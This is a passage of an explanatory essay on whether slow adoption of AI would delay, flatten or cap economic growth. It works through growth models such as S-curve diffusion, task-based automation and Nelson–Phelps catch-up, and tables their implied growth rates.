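# Does slow adoption delay or cap economic growth from AI?

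## What would it mean for slow adoption to delay or cap growth?

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) reports that US growth has held steady at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of electric light, the car, antibiotics and the internet. Some economists and AI researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to multiply that rate several times over. Others reply that firms and institutions adopt new technology slowly, however good it is. Slow adoption could delay the boom, spread the same gains over so many years that no single year looks like a boom, or hold growth down permanently.

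### Why AI might raise growth sharply

"Explosive" growth usually means growth of at least 30% a year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with 35 years at 2%. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) applies the threshold to gross world product, the total output of all countries. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also requires output to exceed its highest level in any earlier year by 30%, so that a rebound from a crash does not count.

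The case for such growth starts from a shortage of labour. An economy can use part of its output to build more machines, but extra machines are of little use without people to run them, and it cannot build more people. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) explain the familiar 2% growth rate by this shortage. Because labour is scarce, lasting growth has to come from technology that makes each worker more productive. AI that could do people's jobs would end the shortage. A developer could train a system once and then run as many copies as the available chips allow. Part of what the copies produce would pay for more chips to run more copies, so the workforce could grow as fast as the economy could invest in it.

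Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that, even with no technical progress, output could grow by more than 30% a year if the computing needed for AI to replace one worker cost about $15,000 and the economy saved a fifth of its income, an ordinary rate for a Western country. The $15,000 figure rests on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times as much as assumed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices, though they expected hardware prices to keep falling.

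AI could also do research, which Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat separately from its use in making goods. Everyone can use the same idea at once, so an economy that doubles its workers, its machines and its ideas more than doubles its output. Pulling the other way, new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu state the condition under which growth still speeds up:

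β + λ/φ > 1

Here β is the percentage rise in output from 1% more machines and AI workers, and λ/φ is the eventual percentage rise in productivity from 1% more research effort. They take 0.32 as the best estimate of λ/φ for the United States, so β has to exceed 0.68. β would be 1 if doubling the machines and AI workers doubled output.

The research argument is weaker. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research may not transform growth by itself. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues find that faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 even in their most extreme scenario, because research still has to wait for physical work. They call this a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

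### Capability and use

These arguments all concern AI that is already in use throughout the economy, and a capable system still has to be adopted that widely. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation in which growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, while 30% growth requires automating roughly 50–70%. Growth in the simulation depends on the share of tasks AI actually performs.

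By late 2026 the best AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year earlier, the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, doubt that such growth is near, but they write that the explosion in capabilities is already happening.

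Businesses' use of AI lags well behind what it can do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of a US Census Bureau survey, estimates that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function in the winter of 2025–26. More than half of those firms used it in three functions or fewer.

Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, when products and workflows include it, and when productivity or jobs measurably change. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the two are forecasting different events.

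### The economists' vocabulary

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, including both how many people or firms adopt it and how intensively they use it. A law firm counts as an adopter whether each lawyer asks a chatbot one question a week or AI does all its contract review. Adoption estimates also depend on whether they count workers or firms. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, more than double the share of firms in the Census survey. Economists described AI adoption to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve as "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). An adoption friction is anything that slows or limits the use of a technology that already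 works, such as retraining, reorganisation, approval or law.

Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve, with a few pioneers at the start, then a rush, then a tail of stragglers. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve. If s is the share of possible users who have adopted, then

ds/dt = k · s · (1 − s)

so the pace depends both on how many users there are to copy and on how many people remain to be won over. With k at 0.44 per year, a technology takes ten years to go from 10% of users to 90%, and it spreads fastest at the halfway point, by about 11 percentage points a year.

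Adoption stops adding to growth at the top of the S-curve, when nobody is left to adopt. For many innovations, the boost to growth ends there. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne et al., 2026) contrasts these innovations with inventions that improve the process of inventing, such as the microscope, and with general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used across the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane et al., 2026) says that AI appears to have all of these characteristics, but finds only a small effect on productivity so far.

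For such questions, economists often use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. If a bakery makes 5% more bread with the same staff and ovens, its TFP has risen by 5%.

A level effect is a one-time rise in output, while a growth effect is a lasting change in how fast output grows. An economy that gets a one-time boost of 10% is still 10% richer a century later than it would have been. If its growth rate rises from 2% to 3% instead, after a century it is more than two and a half times as rich as it would have been. But Erdil and Besiroglu point out that a large enough level effect, arriving fast enough, would produce explosive growth until output reached its new level.

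The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is high for gas and electric heaters, which substitute well for each other, and below one for flour and ovens, which don't. When the elasticity is below one, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. A baker with a warehouse of flour and a single oven can bake only as much bread as the oven can handle. Jones calls such bottlenecks "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times the transistors that people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute.

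### Delay, flattening and cap

Suppose that full use of AI would make an economy's output ten times as large, ignoring ordinary growth. If firms adopt AI promptly and output rises to that level at a constant rate over eight years, it grows by 33% a year, which is fast enough to count as explosive growth.

Slow adoption delays growth if the economy follows the same growth path but starts later. For example, if legal restrictions hold up the use of AI for 20 years and then lapse, the economy doesn't grow for those 20 years, then grows at the same 33% a year for eight years. It reaches ten times its starting size in year 28 instead of year 8.

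Flattening spreads the same total gain over more years, which lowers the peak growth rate. If firms need 40 years to work AI into everything they do, the tenfold gain comes to about 6% a year. People end up just as rich, but growth is never explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that their argument from level effects is open to this objection, because the gain might arrive slowly.

A cap is a limit that waiting does not remove, and it can apply to the growth rate or to the level of output. If every round of change had to pass through a slow human process that held growth to 5% a year forever, output would still reach ten times its starting size after about 47 years and a hundred times after about 94. That cap would limit how fast the economy grows, but not how rich it can eventually become. If instead AI never entered large parts of the economy and the total gain stopped at 50%, growth could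 also average about 5% a year for eight years, but it would then end, and output would never reach ten times its starting size.

Some of these futures would be hard to tell apart in year 5. Growth would be about 6% on the flattened path and about 5% under either kind of cap. On the delayed path, growth would not yet have risen at all, even though it would later become explosive. A few years of modest growth are therefore weak evidence for a cap. Better evidence would be what is holding adoption back and whether it will still be doing so in fifty years.

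A ceiling on the level of output can also sit so high that it leaves room for explosive growth on the way up. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which a fraction f of tasks stays out of AI's reach while AI does the rest in practically unlimited amounts. Output then rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ expresses the elasticity of substitution σ between tasks, through ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. With a tenth of tasks left over and an elasticity of one half, the ceiling is a hundredfold gain, enough for more than 17 years of growth at 30%. With a quarter of tasks left over and an elasticity of one third, it drops to eightfold, which such growth would exhaust in about eight years. The authors admit that the assumption of unlimited AI output can flatter the numbers. Jones's illustrative figures are far lower. In one of them, which Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade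 or two at least* (2026) reports, AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19%. Over twenty years that would add less than one percentage point a year to growth.

A cap on the growth rate can also be high, so knowing that growth is capped tells us little without an estimate of the cap. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where machines can do all the work but land, which is in fixed supply, earns 5% of income. The limited land keeps growth from accelerating forever, but the economy still settles at a steady growth rate more than ten times the old one.

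### "By when" and "whether"

How much these distinctions matter depends on the question. A finance ministry planning for 2035 wants to know when growth will take off. For the ministry, a 20-year delay and a permanent cap are nearly the same, because in either case the boom doesn't arrive within the planning period. Moll and Imas address this question of timing. They call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and make no claim about 2080.

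Delay and a cap imply opposite answers to the question of whether AI will ever transform growth. Someone who argues for delay accepts the whole case for acceleration except the date, while someone who argues for a cap rejects at least part of that case. Flattening falls in between, because the total gain is the same but there are no years of explosive growth. That would matter a great deal to anyone worried about how fast institutions have to adjust, and much less to anyone who cares only how rich people eventually become.

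Sarma and colleagues list the speed of diffusion among the main questions that divide AI forecasters. Some think organisations, laws and physical infrastructure will determine the pace of change however capable AI becomes. Others expect sufficiently capable AI to remove the obstacles to its own adoption.

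## How much does a slow rollout lower the peak growth rate?

How far a slow rollout lowers growth depends on the size of the total gain and the number of years it takes. When output rises by a factor of G over T years, growth averages

G^(1/T) − 1

a year. A late start changes neither G nor T, while a slow rollout makes T larger. Leaving aside ordinary growth of about 2%, the averages are:

| Total gain | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
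|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 26% | 12% | 6% |
| Hundredfold | 58% | 26% | 12% |

For growth to average 30% a year, a tenfold gain in output has to arrive within about 9 years. Because growth compounds, a hundredfold gain has to arrive within about 18. Even an enormous gain can arrive too slowly to be explosive. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, a 10,000-fold rise in world output spread evenly over 80 years is growth of 12% a year.

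### Where a hundredfold gain could come from

The hundredfold figure comes from a model in which Erdil and Besiroglu treat the economy as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. Output is

Y = A · (∫ I_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where I_i is the amount of input, such as labour, that goes into task i, the integral adds up all the tasks, and A is general productivity. The exponent ρ is negative, so the elasticity of substitution is below one and a neglected task becomes a bottleneck.

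Before AI, output is highest when inputs are spread evenly across tasks. Suppose AI then takes over all but a fraction f of the tasks and can do them in unlimited amounts. The automated tasks no longer limit output, and this alone raises it by a factor of f^(1/ρ). The people who used to do those tasks can also move to the remaining ones, each of which then gets 1/f times as much labour as before. Together, the two effects give the ceiling from the previous section, f^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

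In the hundredfold case, where a tenth of tasks remain and the elasticity is one half (ρ = −1), output would rise only tenfold if workers stayed in their current jobs. The other factor of ten depends on workers changing jobs, which can take years of retraining.

Optimistic and pessimistic estimates differ partly because some leave out the gain from moving workers to the tasks machines can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks in unlimited amounts and never do the other 5%. Their formula leaves out this gain, and at their preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.3, it gives an increase in output by a factor of about 3.6. Counting the gain would raise that factor to about 72.

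Erdil and Besiroglu think the gain would probably arrive fast enough for explosive growth, and they put the slowest plausible transition at 30 to 40 years. But a hundredfold gain spread evenly over 40 years is only 12% growth a year. With a transition that slow, growth would become explosive only if much of the gain came within a few years.

### Adding an adoption curve

The hundredfold figure compares an economy before and after automation, without modeling the transition. The calculation below, which is not in Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, adds the transition. It assumes that the share of tasks AI performs, d, follows a logistic S-curve, rising by κ · d · (1 − d) a year, where κ sets the speed of adoption.

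The remaining share of tasks, 1 − d, then shrinks at a rate of κd a year. With unlimited AI input on the tasks it has taken over, and with σ as the elasticity of substitution, output grows at a rate of

κd / (1 − σ)

Jones and Tonetti derive the general version of this relationship. In their model, automating a fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of labour's productivity.

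Suppose AI takes 30 years to go from 10% of tasks to 90%, which makes κ about 0.15, and that σ is one half. The results, converted to yearly growth, are:

| Year | Share of tasks AI performs | Output, as a multiple of its level before AI | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.2 | 3% |
| 15 | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| 30 | 90% | 100 | 30% |
| 46 | 99% | 10,000 | 34% |

Adoption is fastest in year 15, when AI is taking over almost 4% of all tasks a year. By year 30 it is taking over little more than 1% a year, yet the growth rate is nearly twice as high. Growth depends on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that remain. Going from 50% to 51% of tasks automated removes a fiftieth of the remaining bottlenecks, while going from 90% to 91% removes a tenth of them. Each step also frees workers to concentrate on fewer jobs.

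Since d cannot exceed 1, growth cannot exceed κ/(1 − σ), so a slow enough rollout keeps growth from ever becoming explosive. When σ is one half, slow enough means taking more than about 33 years to go from 10% to 90%. A 40-year rollout limits growth to just under 25% a year.

Early data fall on both sides of that line. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits logistic curves to two measures of AI's spread. A McKinsey survey of companies gives a speed of 0.25, which implies about 18 years from 10% to 90%. The share of AI jobs among US postings on the site Indeed gives 0.13, or about 34 years. Neither measures how much of the work AI does. The McKinsey series also has only nine data points, and the curve fits them loosely.

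### How the rollout ends

Suppose that AI takes over 1% of all tasks every year for a century, with the same elasticity and the same unlimited input. Growth is 2% in the first year and only 4% around year 50, but it passes 30% in year 93 and keeps rising. This rollout takes far longer than the 40-year S-curve, but only this one ends in explosive growth.

The reason is that the century-long rollout automates the last five tasks in every hundred as quickly as any other five, and each one automated is a larger share of those that remain. An S-curve rollout slows near the end, when it automates a roughly constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never quite finishes. Aghion and colleagues show that this kind of automation can lead to steady growth, with no explosion.

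Erdil and Besiroglu's reply to the objection that automation will be slow assumes that the rollout doesn't slow down. They simulate a hundredfold total gain with tasks automated at a constant rate, and growth starts slowly but becomes extremely fast towards the end. The lower the elasticity, the more of the gain arrives late. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, concludes that it is hard to imagine full automation without explosive growth. It also lists the possibility that automation takes a century or more among the strongest arguments against explosive growth. In the examples above, how long automation takes matters less than whether it slows down near the end.

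Their estimate of 30 to 40 years doesn't settle that question either, because it is an estimate of when AI will be able to do the work, and firms might take much longer to let it. They based it on the computing power needed to train AI that can do every task, which they think is at most ten billion times what is needed for AI to start noticeably affecting the economy.

Past rates of automation give some reason to doubt that adoption will finish quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7% of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950. They use about 4% for the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast. With an elasticity of 0.3, the 1.7% rate implies growth of about 2.4% a year, close to the historical US rate. The 30-year S-curve requires an automation rate of about 7% a year at its midpoint and nearly 15% towards the end.

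Those historical rates are rough. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was at different dates, and they call the measurement "heroic". But even if the rates are off by a factor of two, automation on the S-curve would still be much faster than in the computer industry. The late surge in the 30-year example comes from the curve's shape, and nobody has yet observed automation that fast across a whole economy.

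### Weaker AI, weaker substitution and incomplete adoption

The 30-year example also makes generous assumptions about AI and the economy. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the rest. Like the earlier example, the rows are new calculations with Erdil and Besiroglu's model.

| Change to the 30-year rollout | Total gain | Highest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 34% |
| Workers do not move to the remaining tasks | No limit | 16% |
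| Elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | No limit | 23% |
| AI supplies 99 times the old input to each task | Hundredfold | 21% |
| AI supplies 9 times the old input to each task | Tenfold | 11% |
| Adoption stops at 90% of tasks | Hundredfold | 16% |
| Adoption stops at 50% of tasks | Fourfold | 5% |

Only the original version reaches 30%.

Limits on AI's output change when growth peaks as well as how high it gets. If AI supplies nine times the old input to each task, full automation gives the economy only ten times its old inputs, including those from people. Growth peaks at 11% when AI does a little over half of all tasks, then declines. The surge at the end disappears, because removing the last human bottlenecks helps little once AI's capacity is the limit. For growth to reach 30% in a 30-year rollout, AI would have to supply roughly 5,000 times the old input.

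Whether that is plausible depends largely on how many chips the world can make. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then in existence could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. More chips, and more efficient ones, would raise that number. If AI's capacity kept growing during the rollout, it would add growth that the fixed multiples in the table leave out. The economy would still have to pay for the machines. Aghion and colleagues note that if automation outpaces investment by enough, output can come to depend almost entirely on machines, so that growth depends on how fast the economy can build them.

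With limited AI, explosive growth needs a faster rollout. Growth from a tenfold gain peaks at 30% if AI goes from 10% to 90% of tasks in about 12 years, while for a hundredfold gain the same rollout can take about 22 years. Both limits are longer than the 9 and 18 years in the opening arithmetic because an S-curve concentrates growth around its middle instead of spreading it evenly.

The elasticity of one half may be optimistic too. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite lower estimates, including an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies. They also argue that such estimates overstate the elasticity between tasks, because firms automate more tasks when labour becomes expensive, which makes capital and labour look like better substitutes than the tasks themselves are. With an elasticity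 of 0.3 and unlimited AI, growth reaches 30% only if the spread from 10% to 90% takes less than about 24 years.

If adoption stops before AI does every task, growth eventually falls back to the rate the economy would have had without AI. If it stops at 90% of tasks, the economy still becomes a hundred times as large, but growth peaks at 16%, when AI does about two-thirds of tasks, because adoption slows well before it reaches its ceiling. The extra growth ends at 90%, the point at which growth became explosive in the original example. Even if adoption stopped at 99%, growth would peak at only about 27%.

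### Will the last tasks hold out?

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for at least several decades. Their examples include looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. In their model, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. If people always have to do a few such tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

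It could take decades to find out which of these is happening. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the two paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. They also simulate an economy in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. In Jones's May 2026 update of that simulation, growth reaches 13% by 2040. Jones concludes that growth could explode, "but slowly".

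Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) instead predicts a growth rate of at least 30% by 2040. The post argues that a century of data is a poor guide to the last tasks to be automated, because AI now learns skills that carry over from one task to another. It predicts that robots will match a typical human worker at general labour by around 2030. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy, and the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks would no longer matter.

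That last step goes too far, because a shortage of electricity can limit output just as a shortage of workers can. The size of the effect still depends on how easily other inputs can replace electricity. The stronger point is that an economy can build power stations but not people. Most of the disagreement is about the forecast for robots, and Bayesian Investor accepts that faster automation in Jones and Tonetti's model should produce faster growth.

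*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) raises a different objection to Jones and Tonetti's model, in which new ideas come from a single pool that improves machines across all tasks. The post argues that inventors would in practice have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks. That could keep automation from slowing near the end, making it more like the century-long rollout than the S-curve. The post acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

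The incentive to automate more tasks would be large. In the 30-year example, raising AI's share of tasks from 90% to 91% increases the output of the whole economy by 23%. A gain of that size would pay for a great deal of engineering, but engineering would not help with a task that the law reserves for people.

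## When do adoption frictions change the long-run growth rate?

In the previous section, AI took over a fixed list of tasks. But technology keeps improving while firms are still learning to use last year's version, so most firms are always behind the frontier, the best technology available. This lag does not have to slow growth, because an economy that always uses six-year-old technology grows as fast as the frontier did six years ago.

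Slow adoption lowers the long-run growth rate in two situations: when there is a limit on how much firms can improve in a year, however far behind they are, and when the frontier advances only if people use the technology. Growth rates in this section compound continuously, so a 30% rate means 35% growth over a full year.

### Growing at full speed, some years behind

The standard model of catching up comes from Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). They wanted to explain why education has economic value. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt useful innovations earlier, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because those farmers could better judge which innovations would work. It made sense for farmers with less schooling to wait until a neighbour had profited from the new technique.

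In their model, T is the level of the best available technology and A is the level of the technology in use. Each year the economy closes a fraction φ of the gap between them:

A' = φ(T − A)

Here A' is the yearly rise in A, and φ measures the speed of adoption. (It has nothing to do with the φ in the earlier condition about research.) Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the technology in use:

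A'/A = φ(T/A − 1)

Suppose the frontier grows at a steady rate g. If A grows more slowly than that, the ratio T/A rises, and a higher ratio makes A grow faster. If A grows faster than the frontier, the ratio falls and A slows down. The two growth rates end up equal, and the technology in use settles at a constant share of the frontier:

A/T = φ/(φ + g)

So φ affects how far the economy stays behind the frontier, but not its long-run growth rate. If φ is 0.05 and the frontier grows at 30% a year, the technology in use settles at one seventh of the frontier. The economy then also grows at 30% a year, but about 6.5 years behind, because the frontier takes that long to grow sevenfold.

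With the same φ and a frontier growing at 2%, the technology in use would reach 71% of the frontier and lag it by about 17 years. Faster frontier growth widens the output gap but shortens the lag. In this model, the lag never exceeds 1/φ, which is 20 years here, however fast the frontier grows.

Parente and Prescott (1994), in *Barriers to Technology Adoption and Development*, use similar reasoning to explain why some countries are much richer than others. In their model, barriers raise the amount a firm must invest to adopt a more advanced technology. They fitted the model to steady US growth and Japan's postwar boom, and found that plausible differences in barriers between countries could account for the huge differences in income.

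Removing barriers of this kind can cause a large boom, but it raises the level of income, not the long-run growth rate. In the Nelson–Phelps model, suppose a reform doubles φ from 0.05 to 0.10 while the frontier grows at 2%. Growth immediately doubles to 4%, then drifts back to 2% as the gap narrows, leaving the economy 17% richer than it would have been. With a frontier growing at 30%, the same reform would briefly push growth to 60% and leave the economy 75% richer.

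### A limit on yearly improvement

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare the Nelson–Phelps equation with a logistic version. Leaving out a term for a country's own inventions, the logistic version is

A'/A = φ(1 − A/T)

The part in brackets is always less than one, so growth can never exceed φ. If φ is 0.05, the economy never grows faster than 5% a year, even if the frontier grows at 30%.

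The two equations look similar and give similar results when the frontier grows slowly. If the frontier grows at 2%, both economies also grow at 2%. The technology in use settles at 71% of the frontier in the Nelson–Phelps version and at 60% in the logistic version. The table shows what happens if frontier growth then rises to 30%.

| Years after the frontier speeds up | Nelson–Phelps: growth | Nelson–Phelps: share of frontier | Logistic: growth | Logistic: share of frontier |
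|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 71% | 2% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 24% | 4% | 16% |
| 10 | 26% | 16% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 30% | 14% | 5% | 0.4% |

In the logistic economy the lag never settles. It lengthens by about ten months every year.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions against productivity growth in 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, using years of schooling as a proxy for the ability to adopt. Their main estimates favour the logistic version. They calculated that in 1960 a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling for its productivity to keep pace with that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

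This is only modest evidence about AI. When Benhabib and Spiegel used average schooling over the whole period instead of schooling in 1960, the estimates pointed the same way but were too imprecise to rule out a form midway between the two. The countries that fell behind had almost no schooling, and the frontier was moving slowly. Nobody has data on how a rich economy responds to a frontier that grows at 30% a year, the case in which the two equations' predictions differ most.

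The limit was also temporary for most of those countries. By 1995 only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly. The others had risen above it by educating more people, which raises φ in the model.

### Can firms skip steps?

The Nelson–Phelps equation holds exactly if a fraction φ of firms, chosen at random each year, replace their technology with the best available. A firm that is ten years behind catches up all at once. In the logistic version, a firm can each year gain at most a fixed percentage of what it already has, so falling further behind eventually stops raising its growth rate.

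Benhabib and Spiegel trace this difference to the cost of imitation. If copying gets cheaper without limit as a country falls further behind, its growth rate can rise to match the frontier's, however fast the frontier grows. But if copying always costs at least some minimum, the country's growth rate has a ceiling. They suggest that very advanced technology may be hard for a country far behind to use because it suits a different mix of workers and machines.

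Another common argument for the logistic version is that single technologies often spread along an S-curve. Stokey (2018) describes the classic example, Zvi Griliches's 1957 study of hybrid corn, in which adoption within each American region closely followed a logistic curve.

S-shaped adoption of each invention does not limit the growth of the whole economy. Suppose that each year's inventions start with 1% of users and take 30 years to go from 10% to 90%, and that each one adds to output separately. If the frontier grows at 30% a year, the technology in use also grows at 30%, about 13 years behind the frontier, because many inventions are spreading at once and each year's inventions add more than the last year's. Slow adoption limits the growth rate only if firms have to finish adopting one invention before they can start on the next.

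Companies can usually skip versions of software. One that ignored five generations of an AI model can start with the sixth, often through the same interface. Adoption can also be quick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says AI coding assistants came into wide use among software developers within one to four years of release.

Physical capital also fits the Nelson–Phelps equation fairly well. If a twentieth of factories and vehicles wear out each year and their owners replace them with the latest designs, φ is 0.05, and the new equipment can be far better than the old. But the industries that make the equipment have to be able to build enough of it. If the number of machines they can build depends on how many they already have, the rate at which machines can multiply limits how fast the economy can grow.

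The logistic version most plausibly applies to organisations. People learn new routines by building on old ones, and a company can absorb only so much change at a time. A firm that can reorganise only once every two years, and becomes at most 10% more productive each time, can raise its productivity by at most about 5% a year.

New firms can avoid that limit by starting with the latest methods. But Acemoglu (2024) reports in his lecture slides, *14.452 Economic Growth*, that firms and plants opening and closing account for only about 25% of average productivity growth in studies of individual industries. The rest comes from plants that stay in business, which suggests that economies have depended mostly on existing organisations improving.

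That balance would probably change if the frontier grew at 30%. After 20 years in the logistic example, the best available technology is nearly 280 times as productive as the technology in use. A newcomer with even a small part of that advantage could undercut every established firm. Nelson and Phelps made a similar point about a simpler model of theirs, in which every technology arrives after a fixed delay. They thought it unreasonable to assume that the delay doesn't depend on how profitable the new technique is. So a limit on how fast old organisations change will cap an economy's growth only if something also keeps new organisations from replacing them.

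### When the frontier depends on use

In both equations so far, the frontier advances at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Suppose instead that it advances only through technology in use:

T' = δA

The constant δ is the growth rate the economy would have if everyone adopted the best technology immediately, because A would then equal T. Adoption still follows the Nelson–Phelps equation, so firms can skip steps.

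On a steady path, A and T grow at the same rate, r. The equation for the frontier then becomes rT = δA, which means that T/A = δ/r. Putting this into the adoption equation gives

r = φ(δ/r − 1)

or r² + φr − φδ = 0. The positive solution is

r = (−φ + √(φ² + 4φδ)) / 2

Growth now depends on φ. With δ at 0.3, growth is 10% a year if φ is 0.05 and 21% if φ is 0.5. The slower economy grows at 10% for as long as φ stays at 0.05, so it does not catch up with the faster one's path later.

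Better research only partly makes up for slow adoption. If δ doubles to 0.6 while φ stays at 0.05, growth rises from 10% to 15%. Most of the new discoveries widen the gap between what is possible and what people use.

The frontier could also advance partly by itself and partly through use. In that case

T' = γT + δA

where γ is the growth rate the frontier could keep up with no adoption at all. The middle column below sets γ at 0.1 and δ at 0.2, so that growth with immediate adoption is still 30%.

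| Speed of adoption, φ | Growth if the frontier advances by itself | Growth if it advances partly through use | Growth if it advances only through use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 20% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 24% | 21% |
| Immediate | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Slow adoption cannot push growth below γ. To estimate how much it lowers growth, we would need to know how much of the frontier's progress could continue without customers.

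Even a fixed waiting period reduces growth if the frontier depends on use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that medical AI that matches human accuracy in research often needs another three to five years for approval, integration into clinics and training of doctors. With a five-year wait for every technology, growth would stay at 30% if the frontier advanced by itself, but would fall to about 15% if it advanced only through use, because each advance would have to wait for the previous one to come into use.

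Acemoglu's lecture draws a similar contrast between two models. In the first, the world frontier grows at a given rate, and countries with higher adoption costs are poorer but grow just as fast. In the second, countries draw on the average of the technology they have all adopted, so higher adoption costs in any country lower growth everywhere.

Adoption costs can have a large effect on long-run growth in Acemoglu's second model. Suppose all countries are identical, and households require a return of 2% with no growth, plus two percentage points for each point of growth. If investment returns 8%, growth is 3%. Doubling the cost of adoption halves the return to 4%, and growth falls to 1%.

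A single country usually has little effect on the technological frontier. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) uses a version of the Nelson–Phelps equation to model a country that imports its AI, perhaps by using a foreign language model over the web. If such a country adopts slowly, it falls behind, but AI developers elsewhere keep advancing the frontier. Slow adoption could cap world growth only if it occurred among the users whose money or data support those advances. Software developers may contribute much more of that support than their share of the workforce suggests, and they adopt quickly.

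### What could tie AI progress to its use?

Slow adoption affects AI research most directly through developers' revenue. Developers pay for chips and staff with money from sales, or from investors who expect sales later. Slow sales need not slow research straight away, because investors can cover the shortfall for years if they believe adoption is coming, though they are unlikely to do so forever.

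Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti (2021) model firms that can invent, adopt or keep the technology they have. In the long run, the model economy grows at the highest rate that inventors achieve, and adoption conditions affect that rate by changing the reward for inventing. Easier adoption can raise or lower that reward, depending on who adopts. Barriers that hold back customers, such as hospitals buying an AI system, slow the frontier because the developer earns less. Barriers that hold back imitators may speed it up, since a developer loses business when a competitor copies its system.

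Adoption may also affect the AI frontier by generating data. Trammell and Korinek suggest that further advances in AI may require developers to record much of what people learn at work. Without those records, AI research could run short of information about the real economy, no matter how many AI scientists were doing it. If useful data grows in proportion to output, the frontier depends on adoption in roughly the way the feedback equation describes. This dependence would be weaker if AI systems could learn from simulations or their own experiments.

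The size of the economy limits the computing power available for research, because the economy has to produce the chips. For now, that limit is far off. Trammell and Korinek note that information-processing equipment accounts for less than 2% of US output. They estimate that by early 2026 the world's stock of Nvidia chips could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months.

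The slack would eventually run out. If spending on this equipment rose from 2% of output to 20%, that would support nearly eight years of growth at 30%, even with no growth in the rest of the economy. After that, spending more on chips would require a larger economy, although chips could still become more efficient. AI companies could make a lot of progress before then, including on the obstacles to adoption.

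Energy is harder to replace in the short run than in the long run. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is well below one at first but rises considerably over time. They also point out that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. Slow construction of power stations could hold up AI for years, but that would be a delay rather than a cap unless construction stayed slow permanently.

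Of the four links, data seems the most likely to last. Developers can borrow money, and companies can build chips and power stations ahead of demand, but nobody can record how people use a system until they use it. It is still uncertain how heavily AI research depends on such records.

### If the frontier keeps accelerating

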